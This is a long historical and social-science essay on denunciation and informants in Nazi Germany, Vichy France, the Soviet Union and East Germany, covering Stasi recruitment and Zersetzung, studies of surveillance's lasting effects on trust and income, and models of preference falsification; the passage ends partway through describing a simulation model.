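Sometimes political and private motives cannot be separated. Marszolek, in *Das Denunzieren als eine üble Zeiterscheinung muß nachdrücklich bekämpft werden* (2002), retells a case from Vandana Joshi's doctoral thesis, which used the Düsseldorf files to study denouncers and gender. In 1939 a woman identified as Frau H. went to the Gestapo about her husband. She described his drinking and years of beatings, including one in which he broke her leg. Then she came to what she called the most important point, that he was a leftist who cursed the government and called Hitler and Göring criminals. Frau H. evidently wanted to be rid of a violent man and had worked out which of her complaints the Gestapo would act on, but the political accusation may still have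 been true. Marszolek concludes that the customary division between political and private motives needs rethinking.

Women like Frau H. were a minority among denouncers. Dörner found that women made only about 16 per cent of the reports of hostile remarks in Krefeld, 19 per cent in Lower Franconia and 25 per cent in the Palatinate, although some German writers have called denunciation a female domain. He thinks the proportions may be different for reports of race defilement and of contact with foreign workers.

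Most of these people informed without being threatened or paid. A 1937 law obliged civil servants to report anything that might endanger the state or the Nazi Party, but other Germans had no general duty to do so, so the system was close to Bergemann's volunteer model. In 1939 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, planned a "people's reporting service" with penalties for those who kept quiet. According to Mallmann, the regime gave up the idea because it might damage national solidarity.

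### Two caricatures of Hitler

In a case Mann reconstructed, a minor Nazi official in Düsseldorf passed two caricatures to the head of his local party branch in September 1937. One showed Hitler in a comic pose. The branch head gave both drawings to the Gestapo. Their owner told the officers that an artist he knew had made them in 1934. He added that the artist was half Jewish and was constantly undermining the Third Reich.

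In October the Gestapo arrested a former artist who now ran a thriving pub in the old town. He doubted that the drawings were his, and pointed to his wholly "Aryan" ancestry and to the help he had given a unit of the SA, the party's paramilitary wing. After 12 days in a Gestapo cell and several interrogations, he admitted drawing them but said he had done so before the Nazis came to power. He called the accusation an act of revenge by a former friend and business partner.

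The investigation supported his account. The accuser had had an affair with the artist's aunt. She left him after he embezzled money, then testified against him in court. Several witnesses confirmed this, but the Gestapo still sent the case to the Düsseldorf public prosecutor. He referred it to the People's Court in Berlin, which tried political crimes, as a possible case of preparing high treason. The prosecutor there found too little evidence and sent the file back. Another prosecutor, at the Düsseldorf special court, considered a charge of insulting Hitler but eventually dropped it. The authorities also began proceedings to revoke the man's pub licence, but dropped those too.

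The artist received no formal sentence, but he had already spent 12 days in a cell and faced a possible treason trial. Mann found that the Gestapo detained a quarter of the people denounced for private reasons, holding them for three days on average before accepting that the charge was baseless.

Such cases also took up police time. The Gestapo filled two volumes of more than 100 pages each on an engineer at a metals institute whose director, who was fighting him over a patent, had accused him of betraying secrets. Officers left angry notes in the files about wasted days, and the regime repeatedly tried to discourage frivolous reports. Two days after the war began, Heydrich ordered that people who denounced others without justification for personal reasons should receive a warning or, if they had acted maliciously, be sent to a concentration camp. In 1941 the head of the Gestapo, Heinrich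 Müller, told his offices to check especially carefully why a husband or wife had reported the other, in case the accuser only wanted grounds for divorce.

Some false accusers were punished. In 1935 a man planted a communist leaflet in the sofa of his lover's husband and telephoned the Gestapo, which arrested the husband and, to the accuser's surprise, the lover too. He lost his nerve and rang again to explain, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. But Mann found no sign that the Gestapo acted against the institute's director.

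### What happened to the accused

The penalty depended heavily on who the accused was. Lorenz Nowaczyk, whose case Weyland studied, was a disabled miner in Duisburg with three sons in the army. In April 1941 a neighbour reported him for shouting that Poles were not afraid of Germans. He replied that the trouble had started over sorting rubbish in a shared bin and that she had called him a "Polack". The officer questioned witnesses, found no proof that Nowaczyk was pro-Polish and attributed the complaint to a long feud. Nowaczyk went home with a warning after a night in custody.

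Weyland found that many cases ended similarly. Officers counted steady work, military service and children in Nazi organisations in a suspect's favour, since the Ruhr was short of labour and disloyal citizens of Polish descent were not a priority. Denouncers could start an investigation but could not choose its outcome, which Weyland treats as evidence against the historian Jan Gross's view that everyone can use the police of a totalitarian state against everyone else.

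Others in the same files fared far worse. Franz Jenek, a worker at the Krupp plant in Essen, was suspected of spying for Poland. A colleague told the Gestapo that Jenek leaned towards Poland but admitted he had no proof. The authorities executed him in August 1940. Officials also sent leaders of Polish associations to concentration camps in September 1939, having watched them for years without needing neighbours to name them. Polish forced labourers lacked even the limited protection that citizenship gave Nowaczyk, and the Gestapo beat or executed some of them for trivial offences.

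The difference was even greater for Jews. According to the historian Eric Johnson's figures from the Krefeld Gestapo files, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Social Characteristics of Defendants in the Krefeld Gestapo Case Files, 1933-1945*, Jews were 16 per cent of defendants before the war and 31 per cent from 1940 onwards. *Gender, race and the Gestapo* (1997), which examines hundreds of case files from Krefeld and Cologne, puts Jews at between 1 and 2 per cent of the two cities' population. According to this study, non-Jewish Germans usually received a warning or went to the public prosecutor, while the Gestapo locked up most Jewish suspects, and Jews were punished ruthlessly for even the smallest infractions. Part of the imbalance must come from the many laws that applied only to Jews.

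A report could be deadly even when it described no offence. The wife of a judge in Frankfurt was jealous of his friendship with two Jewish girls, and she asked the Gestapo to "evacuate" the Jews to the east so that he could not meet them. Neither the Gestapo nor the residents' registration office had a record of the girls as Jewish. The head of the Gestapo's Jewish section in Frankfurt later recalled that the girls went east with the next transport. Mallmann uses the case to show that people could play a part in the Holocaust without being fanatical antisemites. Dörner similarly notes that people who denounced Jews in hiding did not need to allege a crime, because the victims' existence was enough.

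Communists faced severe penalties too, but the Gestapo seldom found them through their neighbours. It relied on informants from inside the movement, many of whom agreed to cooperate to avoid detention or be released from it. Müller told a Gestapo conference in 1937 that officers should consider recruiting every communist they arrested.

### The "self-policing society"

Gellately concluded that German society policed itself, and Mallmann and Paul described it similarly. Several German historians objected, chiefly because voluntary reports could start a large share of cases even if only a small share of people made them.

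The Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports of hostile remarks in 1937, about one for every 4,000 inhabitants. Dörner considers the national count nearly complete only for that year. He estimates that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks went unreported. Some listeners agreed with the remarks. Others did not want to ruin the speaker's family, or feared revenge or their neighbours' contempt. Late in the war they also had to consider what the Allies might do to denouncers. *Gender, race and the Gestapo* draws on a survey in which most elderly people in Cologne said they had broken a Nazi law, for example by listening to foreign radio, while very few had ever come to the Gestapo's attention. Respondents may have flattered themselves after fifty years, so the survey can only suggest how much went unreported.

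Reuband, in *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* (2001), adds that the share of Gestapo cases begun by denunciation does not measure support for the regime. To illustrate his reasoning with an invented example, suppose that people make 10,000 forbidden jokes at home and the police can learn of them only from someone who was there. If one joke in ten is reported, the police open 1,000 cases, and if one in a thousand is reported, they open ten. Either way, every case begins with a denunciation.

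The critics also think that the phrase plays down the regime's part. Dörner stresses that the Nazis made a basic right a crime within days, and that reports of hostile remarks and of listening to foreign radio stopped when the regime fell. Once a report arrived, the Gestapo decided whether to drop it, pass it to the courts or send the accused to a camp. He also rejects the idea that the remarks were mostly vulgar and trivial. Priests, writers and committed Christians were among the accused. In 1942 a special court in Halle sentenced a chemical worker to two and a half years in prison, partly for saying that Goebbels had called grumbling healthy but that anyone who grumbled got arrested.

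Gestapo staffing figures leave out much of the system. Every public office and party organisation had to pass on signs of hostility. Reuband points to a wider system of control that ran from the block warden, who represented the party to the households of a street, through the district party office to the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. These people dealt with a good deal of misbehaviour themselves and may have mattered more in daily life than the Gestapo. Mann's figures give this some support, since a third of the 213 denunciations reached the Düsseldorf Gestapo through local Nazi organisations.

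Mallmann and Paul described the Gestapo as understaffed and over-bureaucratic. Frei asks how anyone can tell whether 40 people in a branch are many or few, and points to the Gestapo's results. By 1936 it had largely destroyed the communists' underground organisations, and it did much the same to those of the Social Democrats. It arrested 7,266 members of the two movements between October 1935 and May 1936. In southern Bavaria it controlled the communist underground so thoroughly that it used an informant to set up new resistance groups that it could then crush. Frei also thinks that most Germans were content with Hitler before the war, so knowing that the Gestapo existed was enough of a threat. In the last phase of the war, when support was collapsing, the Gestapo turned its terror on ordinary Germans as well.

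The historians who stressed denunciation have answered some of this. In his 1997 article, Mallmann concedes that voluntary reports were random and unreliable and could not uncover organised resistance, so he gives informants as much space. But he does not accept that the regime's power excuses those who made the reports. The caretaker at the University of Munich who identified the students of the White Rose, a resistance group, as they scattered leaflets could have said he had not recognised them, and nothing would have happened to him. Gellately, in *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), writes that historians should reconsider, in light of the findings, what they mean by willingness, consent and support under a dictatorship. Reuband denies that his correction means most Germans opposed the regime.

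The Gestapo depended heavily on the public to report remarks, friendships and love affairs, and a small minority of the population supplied enough reports. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than "self-policing", because the regime decided what counted as an offence, gave people many offices to report to and set the punishment. It also used other methods against organised opponents.

### The letters of Vichy France

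A much larger number is often quoted for France, where Marshal Pétain's government at Vichy collaborated with the Germans after they defeated the country in 1940. The French supposedly sent the authorities between 3 and 5 million letters of denunciation by 1944, or one for every eight to thirteen of the country's roughly 40 million inhabitants.

Joly, in *Antysemityzm i denuncjowanie Żydów we Francji podczas drugiej wojny światowej*, traced the figure of up to five million anonymous letters to a 1983 book by the journalist André Halimi. Halimi had worked mainly in the archive of the General Commissariat for Jewish Affairs, the Vichy agency that persecuted Jews, but his estimate apparently started from a 1975 magazine article that reported a rumour of three million anonymous letters to the German services. He reached his higher figure by including letters to the French police, and neither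 figure was based on a count.

The surviving records are far smaller. Among 9,000 personal files at the Commissariat, Joly found nearly 300 on people who had been denounced, and the agency's investigators had followed up 184 of these reports. They arrested almost 900 people between autumn 1942 and the liberation, most of them after a denunciation. The Jewish affairs section of the Paris police handled another 2,000 to 3,000 reports that the Gestapo had passed on.

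These numbers cannot replace Halimi's, because they cover only Jews, who made up less than 1 per cent of the population. Joly thinks Jews were probably denounced more often, relative to their numbers, than any other group, but that most denunciations concerned other people. The papers of the Gestapo and the Paris police section were largely destroyed at the liberation, and reports made by telephone or in person left no letter to count. The total is unknown, but nothing in the surviving archives supports a figure in the millions.

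People in France also had stronger incentives to denounce than people in Germany usually did. After the killing of the German commander in Nantes in October 1941, the occupiers promised 15 million francs for information, and Vichy made it a legal duty to report certain crimes. The historian Marcel Baudot estimated that personal interest motivated 50 to 55 per cent of denunciations under the occupation, political conviction about 40 per cent and revenge fewer than 10 per cent. These shares have the same weakness as Mann's, because someone had to infer each motive. *Letters of denunciation in the Lyon Region 1940-1944* (Williams, 2001) examined four cases closely and linked willingness to denounce with economic hardship.

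Even a complete count of letters would overstate the number of people accused. Joly found writers who sent the same accusation to the Commissariat, the Paris police and the Gestapo, and others who wrote again when nothing happened. In July 1941 a roofer wrote anonymously to the Paris police about a communist neighbour, then repeated the accusation in August and signed his name.

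## Recruited informants in the Soviet Union and East Germany, 1930s to 1989

Soviet citizens also wrote enormous numbers of letters to those in power. *Supplicants and Citizens* (Fitzpatrick, 2017) quotes the memoirist Nadezhda Mandelstam: "Which one of us had never written letters to the supreme powers". Many of these letters accused somebody. The collection that Garton Ash reviewed includes an essay by Fitzpatrick on the denunciations of the 1930s and one by the historian Vladimir Kozlov on how officials handled those in police archives from 1944 to 1953.

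East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, chose its informants, signed them up and told them whom to watch.

### Fear and volunteers under Stalin

Soviet denouncers, like those in the volunteer model, received no payment for their letters, but the state threatened people who kept quiet. In 1927 it amended Article 58 of the criminal code to criminalise failure to report a "counter-revolutionary" offence. Scherbakova (2001), in *Die Denunziation in der Sowjetunion und im postsowjetischen Rußland*, considers fear the most important motive in these years. People accused neighbours, colleagues and relatives to prove their own loyalty. Almost everyone was hiding something, such as parents of the wrong class or a relative under arrest, so a denouncer could expose almost anyone.

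People also denounced others out of conviction. Committed communists did so openly, at meetings and in newspapers, and any letters they wrote usually went to the party instead of the secret police. According to a review of Fitzpatrick's *Everyday Stalinism* on the history website Not Even Past, people who denounced others to protect themselves also used the chance to get rid of personal enemies. A letter written for both self-protection and personal gain fits neither of Bergemann's models neatly.

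Scherbakova disputes the common view that Soviet denunciation peaked in 1937. Nikolai Yezhov, who headed the secret police (then called the NKVD) and organised the mass arrests, wanted to show Stalin that the whole people was helping. He ordered regular reports on how many enemies his men had caught thanks to ordinary citizens, but the numbers were so small compared with total arrests that he soon stopped asking. By Scherbakova's figures, the police arrested just over 1.6 million people during the Great Terror, and the authorities sentenced 655,130 to death. When people said that a false denunciation had sent someone to prison, it generally meant that interrogators had beaten his name out of another prisoner.

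It suited the Soviet authorities to blame the terror on malicious individuals. At the party congress of 1939, speakers mentioned one person who had supposedly written 112 denunciations. Many victims also accepted this explanation, because a wicked neighbour was easier to blame than the whole system.

Scherbakova gives no figure for the volunteers, and Russia's archives on denunciation were still closed to historians when she wrote. If volunteers' letters had led to only one in twenty of the 1.6 million arrests, that would still be 80,000 arrests. She thinks there were considerably more volunteers in the late 1940s and early 1950s, the later part of the period that Kozlov studied.

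Denouncers gained little. Housing was very scarce, and some people reported a neighbour hoping to get his room. But the NKVD received 4,327 of the 7,517 rooms that the authorities confiscated in Moscow between August 1937 and February 1938. Denouncing others did not keep people safe either, and the police arrested many denouncers in 1937. As in Spain under the Edict of Grace, people cooperated in the hope of safety, which the authorities did not provide.

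The Soviet police needed thousands of recruited informants to report regularly from every kind of institution. Officials condensed their reports into summaries for the party leadership. In memoirs, people describe being terrified when an officer tried to recruit them. Most tried to avoid recruitment because they believed any closeness to the police made their own arrest more likely.

### The Stasi's staff and informants

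East Germany's communist government founded the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in February 1950. According to *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching material from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, the ministry had about 2,700 full-time staff that year and about 91,000 in October 1989. Around 10,000 of the 91,000 worked in foreign espionage. In the 1980s perhaps a third of the staff had administrative, technical or medical jobs and did no secret-police work.

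The Stasi had perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 informants in June 1953, when a nationwide uprising took it by surprise. It then recruited heavily and had about 108,000 by 1962. The total peaked at more than 200,000 between 1975 and 1977, when East Germans were having more contact with Westerners and the Stasi wanted to monitor it. By 1989 the total had fallen to about 180,000, after officers dropped informants they considered ineffective.

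These totals are partly estimates, because the Stasi's yearly counts survive only for 1983 to 1985 and 1988. The online archive Stasi-Mediathek puts the 1989 total at about 189,000. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives 142,000 for the 1980s. Part of the gap is probably due to differing definitions, because about a fifth of the informants in the Bundesarchiv's total were already known for their loyalty to the state, and some counts leave such people out.

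Most Stasi informants carried out general monitoring of an institution or area. Another 19 per cent helped with logistics and secrecy. Only about 3 per cent belonged to the trusted category that the Stasi assigned to particular suspects, so the number who spied on a named target was far smaller than the total number of informants.

### Choosing, persuading and running an informant

Most of the Gestapo's denouncers came forward on their own, whereas the Stasi chose its informants and generally turned volunteers away, except for West Germans.

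A Stasi officer recruited an informant to fill a gap in his knowledge, for example about a church youth group. He wrote a profile of the person he needed, discreetly looked through everyone who might fit, and collected reports on them from public offices and associations, often on a false pretext. If someone looked promising, he opened a preliminary file and secretly investigated the candidate's opinions, career, family and friends. He arranged a conversation only after this investigation, and he usually waited until the second or third meeting to reveal that he worked for the Stasi.

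Recruitment normally ended with a pledge, handwritten and signed by the candidate, and the choice of a code name. The informant then met his officer every few weeks to hand over reports and receive new tasks. They also discussed the informant's private worries, and the officer might bring a small bonus or a decoration. The arrangement ended when the informant died, lost his cover, firmly refused to continue or had nothing more to offer.

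Officers assessed their informants in writing. A Bundesarchiv booklet reproduces the file of one man, code-named "Schütze", who signed up in February 1981. His officers described him as honest, reliable, single and intelligent. Later, while he was reporting on a discussion group called the Monday Circle, they promoted him to the category for informants in direct contact with the enemy.

*Richtlinie 1/58*, a 1958 directive from East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the MfS, or Stasi), set out four ways to recruit an informant: appealing to political conviction, drawing the person in gradually, using compromising material, or offering something of material interest. The ministry ranked conviction first because it expected convinced informants to be reliable and willing, so officers may have been tempted to record conviction even when it was not the real motive. Most files give conviction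 as the reason for cooperating, but the Stasi's own studies found that the underlying motive was often a wish for advantage or fear of refusing.

One of these studies was a doctoral dissertation at the ministry's law college. According to Stasi-Mediathek's summary, officers rarely used deliberate blackmail and very often relied on persuasion and winning the person's trust. But they also exploited private emergencies, compromising material and fear, especially in the 1950s and 1960s.

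In 1973 an East German court jailed a woman for ten months after she applied to leave the country. Officials put her nine-year-old daughter, Ute, in a children's home and cut the girl off from her family. The government expelled the mother to West Germany in 1975. In 1980 a leaflet in Madrid named Ute as someone whom East Germany was holding against her will, and Stasi officers arranged to meet her secretly with the help of her head teacher. They found her loyal, and in March 1981 she signed an informant's pledge, reproduced by the Bundesarchiv, that contains the word "voluntarily". Officers probably had no need to threaten her, since the state had controlled her upbringing for eight years. She later reported on other people as a student in Dresden and Jena.

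### Zersetzung

An informant's report could lead to an arrest, a lost promotion or a refused university place. From the 1970s it could also lead to *Zersetzung* (roughly, "decomposition"), the Stasi's practice of covertly wrecking a person's reputation, work and relationships.

LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2025), an account by Brandenburg's state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, explains why the method spread. In its first decades the Stasi arrested people it regarded as enemies. After a 1972 treaty with West Germany, East Germany joined the United Nations and signed an international agreement that committed it to human rights. Foreign embassies and press offices opened in East Berlin, and political arrests became embarrassing.

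In 1976 the minister issued Directive 1/76, which made *Zersetzung* a recognised way of closing a case. According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76*, *Zersetzung* often took the place of prosecution. Officers could also combine the two. *Vertiefung Methoden der Stasi*, published by the agency that kept the Stasi's files (BStU), quotes a passage of the directive that recommends this for breaking up groups. The targets were mostly independent peace, environmental and human rights groups, people who had applied to leave the country, and active Christians.

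The minister told officers to mix true, checkable facts that discredited the target with believable false claims that nobody could disprove. He also told them to arrange failures in the target's work and social life until the target lost confidence. Officers stirred up envy and suspicion within groups. Other state bodies could help by banning the target from a profession, calling him up for military service or expelling him. The ministry's law college taught the psychology behind these methods as an academic subject.

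In 1983 the Stasi set out to break up a peace circle in the Pankow district of Berlin. The circle depended on the consent of the local church congregation. Officers targeted a pastor active in the circle by circulating photomontages that portrayed her partner as a deceived husband. The rumour of an affair unsettled the congregation, and after four weeks the pastor reported the unknown culprits to the police. On the Stasi's instructions, the police then summoned her friends, relatives and even strangers for questioning, which spread the story further. They refused to let her withdraw the complaint and closed the inquiry months later without a result.

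The Stasi also used people's fear of informants against them. In November 1976 it arrested several people it had been investigating in Jena but deliberately left one of them, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators told the prisoners or hinted to them that he had testified against them. After East Germany expelled the prisoners to the West, some of them publicly voiced their suspicion of Reiprich, which did not fully disappear until the Stasi's files were opened.

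These methods worked best when the target could not tell what was happening. Officers repeatedly entered one woman's tidy flat in secret and deliberately changed something for her to notice. According to LAkD, the lack of any rational explanation drove her mad. For weeks, strangers came to the door of Wolfgang Templin, a member of the opposition, because someone had answered their small ads in his name with the best offer. He collected the cards they had received, which helped to calm later visitors. After he learned of planned deliveries of live chicks and detectives came to ask about the size of his business, he went public. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the story, and the Stasi stopped.

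Lorenz Nowaczyk, the Duisburg miner whose neighbour reported him to the Gestapo, at least knew of the accusation and could answer it, whereas a target of *Zersetzung* heard no accusation and received no verdict. Colleagues and friends carried out much of the punishment by avoiding him, believing they were acting on their own judgment. The only check was internal control by superiors, which did not protect the target. Officers had to write a detailed plan and have it approved by a head of department or district, or by the minister or his deputy if the target was prominent.

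Nobody knows how many people the Stasi treated in this way. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 had suffered lasting harm.

### Police per head and Bergemann's claim

Bergemann argues that control takes fewer resources when people volunteer their denunciations. The staffing figures seem to bear him out.

| Force | Inhabitants per member of staff |
|---|---|
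| Gestapo in Prussia, 1935 | 25,000 |
| Gestapo in Saxony, 1935 | about 10,500 |
| KGB, the Soviet secret police in its last years | about 600 |
| Stasi, 1989, all staff | about 185 |
| Stasi, 1989, without the third who did no secret-police work | about 280 |

The Stasi ratios are based on a population of 17 million. The KGB ratio comes from the historian Jens Gieseke. Lichter and colleagues cite him when they describe the Stasi's staff as notably large compared with other secret services in the Eastern Bloc. The KGB also commanded the Soviet border troops, so the ratio exaggerates its strength as a secret police force. Its 1930s predecessor, the NKVD, is even harder to compare because it also ran the ordinary police and the labour camps.

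The gap between Nazi Germany and the two communist states is too wide for such details to explain. Yezhov's figures also fit what Bergemann would expect, since an authority that received few voluntary reports used torture to make up for them. But the Gestapo ratio leaves out the Nazi Party's block wardens and offices. The regimes' popularity also differed. Frei thinks most Germans were content with Hitler before the war, whereas about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. A government that so many people wanted to escape would probably have needed more police whatever method it used.

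The Stasi turned volunteers away because it wanted information that people with a grudge rarely supplied, such as what a peace group was planning for next month. Citizens' refusal to report therefore does not explain its growth. The Gestapo, too, had recruited informants when it hunted communists. Bergemann found that people who want something from an official tend to accuse whoever is available. A Stasi officer could limit this problem by choosing the target himself and questioning the informant every few weeks.

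His claim therefore holds best for remarks and private conduct, which neighbours noticed and the Gestapo could police with few staff because of their help. The staffing figures don't show that East Germany could have controlled its opposition with fewer staff by relying on volunteers. The two regimes' success is also hard to compare, because foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, while East Germans brought down their own in 1989 despite its having about one informant for every hundred people.

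### The effect on trust and income

Many historians think the informants did lasting damage to East German society. Lichter and colleagues tested this with county-level data in a paper published in 2021.

They first used Stasi records to calculate the average share of each county's population who were actively spying as informants between 1980 and 1988. In the roughly 92 per cent of counties with data, this share averaged 0.38 per cent and ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, was 0.14 percentage points, or about 1.4 informants per 1,000 people.

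They then linked these figures to the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same East Germans repeatedly since June 1990. They assigned respondents to the county where each had lived in 1989, even if the person moved later.

A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informants to places that were already different. The study therefore relied on the independence of the Stasi's district offices. Berlin made almost every government decision and the 15 districts merely carried them out, but each district's Stasi office decided for itself how to secure its territory. Surveillance was uneven as a result, and the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 per cent of the population but about a third of the people under constant surveillance. The government had also drawn the district borders hurriedly and unsystematically in 1952, often through the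 middle of older provinces, so neighbouring counties on either side of a border could be very similar but under different Stasi offices.

The border comparison pairs such neighbours and asks whether people from the more heavily watched county turned out differently. In simplified form, the equation is

outcome = α + β × informant density + controls + pair effect + error

The pair effect removes whatever the two neighbours had in common. The controls include age, gender, industry, population and votes in 1933. The main estimate, β, is the change in the outcome that goes with a higher density.

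Even neighbouring counties can differ in ways that affect recruitment. A troublesome factory, for example, might have drawn extra informants to a county and also affected later wages there. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects the density of informants but should affect the outcome only through that density. They chose the average density in all the other counties of the same district, which reflects the habits of the district office and cannot depend on one county's factory. They used this average to predict each county's density, then related people's later lives to the predicted density.

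A density one standard deviation higher had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed, 1991 to 2010 | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
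| Monthly income of people in work | about €84 lower |

The loss of income is about the same as from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. The researchers found that lower educational attainment explained much of the economic damage. Political interest was already lower in the first years after reunification, but the effects on income and unemployment became clear only by the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' view that lost trust came first and economic harm followed. The effects were smaller for the respondents' children, born in 1974 or later.

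### What could bias the result

The causation might run the other way, if the Stasi recruited more informants where trust was already low. Lichter and colleagues found no significant link between informant density in the 1980s and conditions in the same counties in the 1920s and 1930s, including turnout, unemployment and self-employment. That is reassuring, but with only 102 observations the estimates are imprecise, and the test could have missed a moderate link.

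Other policies might also have changed at the district border. The instrumental variable does not solve this problem, because it would pick up any difference between districts. The researchers answer that districts had no power to make laws, and that industrial output and the mix of industries did not change systematically at the border. Their results also hardly changed when they controlled for the number of political arrests and the share of party members among local elites.

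Migration could also distort the comparison, but the authorities allocated housing and few people could move freely before 1989. People may also have lost trust only when they learned after 1990 how many informants there had been. The researchers reply that turnout was already lower in the heavily watched counties in the 1990 elections. However, the survey asked about trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008.

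The estimate for trust also depends heavily on the method. In the raw data, people from counties with more informants trusted strangers slightly more. When neighbouring counties across a border were compared, more informants were instead associated with a drop in trust of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Adding the controls more than doubled the drop to 0.09. The researchers conclude that raw correlations are misleading, perhaps because the Stasi sent more informants to places with a more active civic life. But if the paired counties were as alike as the researchers' tests suggest, the controls should have made less difference. The results for political interest are firmer because the estimates have the same sign at every step.

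The study covered only 14 districts, which makes it harder to tell a real effect from chance. Most findings held up in statistical tests designed for this problem, but the effect on self-employment fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Conformity three decades later

D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber (2022) asked in *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* whether people who had learned to conform under the Stasi still did so. They used the same survey and also compared counties across district borders, but did not use the instrumental variable.

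A 2018 survey of several hundred people about life in East Germany was used to check whether they had noticed the heavier surveillance in counties with more informants. Respondents from counties with one standard deviation more informants were more likely to report that someone had denounced them to the Stasi (by about 0.4 standard deviations) and to have read their own file (by about 0.6).

People from these counties also described themselves as less impulsive and less inquisitive. They were 3.7 percentage points, or about a quarter, less likely to place themselves at the far left or far right. They went to church less often, although they were no less religious, and they were ten percentage points more likely to say they were heterosexual. They worried more about immigration and the enlargement of the European Union, and fewer were vegetarian. They handled money cautiously. They were a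 third more likely to hold fixed-interest savings, almost the only kind available in East Germany, and about a tenth less likely to have a loan other than a mortgage.

D'Acunto and colleagues interpret all this as lasting conformity to the norms of the old regime. They tested whether people had simply become more afraid of risk and found no significant difference. But the individual results could have other explanations. Avoiding debt is a respectable habit throughout Germany, and someone who stays away from church in eastern Germany may be doing what the neighbours do. The researchers also chose which answers counted as conformist. Some samples are small, and the finding on sexuality is based on 621 people in a single year.

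D'Acunto and colleagues also report that the density of informants was unrelated to trust, income or higher education, whereas Lichter and colleagues found damage to all three. Several differences in samples and methods might explain this. D'Acunto and colleagues looked at heads of household and household income, and Lichter and colleagues at individuals and their own earnings. Without the instrumental variable, Lichter and colleagues also found a smaller but still significant loss of income. Until someone reconciles the results, the effects on income and trust are less certain than the finding that people in heavily watched counties remember the surveillance.

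## How fear of being reported changes behaviour, from 1990s theory to recent measurements

East Germans from heavily watched counties still remembered the surveillance thirty years later, although the Stasi can only have punished a few of them. Bergemann argues that widespread denunciation also deters people who are never denounced themselves.

### How a few punishments reach many people

Suppose that 500 people in a town tell jokes about the leader and the police punish one of them each year, so each joker's risk is 1 in 500. Anyone who thinks prison is 1,000 times as bad as the joke is enjoyable does better to keep quiet. If 400 people stop for this reason and the police still punish one joker a year, the risk for the remaining 100 rises to 1 in 100, which deters people who enjoy the joke more. The effect is weaker where every case starts with a listener's report, because fewer jokes then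 lead to fewer reports.

People are more afraid when they don't know which listeners would report them. If one acquaintance in twenty would report a joke, a man who tells it to one friend runs a 5 per cent risk of being reported. If he tells it to ten people at a party, the risk is about 40 per cent. People also act on the risk they believe in, so newspapers helped the Gestapo by describing it as all-knowing.

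### Preference falsification

When many people make this calculation, nobody can tell what the others think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they declare. Preference falsification means declaring a preference that differs from the private one.

In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. He ignores how his choice might affect the country, because one voice changes almost nothing. He considers his reputation, since each side rewards its supporters and the rewards grow with its size, and his integrity, since it is unpleasant to say what he doesn't believe. Let x be his private preference, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of people who publicly back the opposition.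 In a simple version of the model, the benefits are:

supporting the government = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

supporting the opposition = S + x

The first term in each line is reputation and the second is integrity. Supporting the opposition becomes the better choice when S is greater than 1 − x, so someone with a private preference of 0.75 speaks up once he expects more than a quarter of the population to support it.

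In a hypothetical village of ten, everyone publicly supports the government until one villager denounces it, which raises S, the share publicly opposed, to 10 per cent. The other nine would join the opposition when S reaches 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 per cent respectively. The first of them joins, which raises S to 20 per cent and brings in the second, and so on until all ten have changed sides. The last four to join privately prefer the government, so they are now the ones falsifying their preferences. If the second of the nine had needed 25 per cent instead of 15, the revolt would have stopped at two people, and an observer could not have told the two cases apart beforehand.

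Kuran used the theory to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would probably survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. He later stressed the role of denunciation in the Soviet Union, where people feared that their neighbours would report them, and those neighbours often feigned enthusiasm out of the same fear.

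The theory is hard to test because private preferences are by definition hidden, and historians can infer them only after a regime has fallen. It explains why a collapse would be unexpected but does not predict when one will happen. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* later turned the theory into a computer model, which produced the expected pattern of rare but sweeping cascades.

### Why people enforce a norm they reject

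Kuran's villagers keep quiet, but they don't punish anyone who speaks out. In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy asked why people enforce rules they privately dislike. They suggest that people who only go along fear being found out, because committed supporters despise them, and that pressing someone else to obey is an easy way to seem sincere. One of their examples is the witch hunt, in which the accused could save themselves only by naming others. The Edict of Grace put Spanish conversos in a similar position.

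Their model consists of 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few "true believers" support a norm and never waver. Everyone else privately opposes it, with a strength of conviction between 0 and 0.38. The main rules are:

- An opponent complies if the share of neighbours pressing for the norm, minus the share pressing against it, is greater than his conviction.
- He also presses others to comply if that difference is greater than his conviction plus 0.125, which represents the cost of enforcing.
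- A believer presses others whenever more than one in eight of his neighbours breaks the norm.

Opponents can also press their neighbours to break the norm if their convictions are strong enough.

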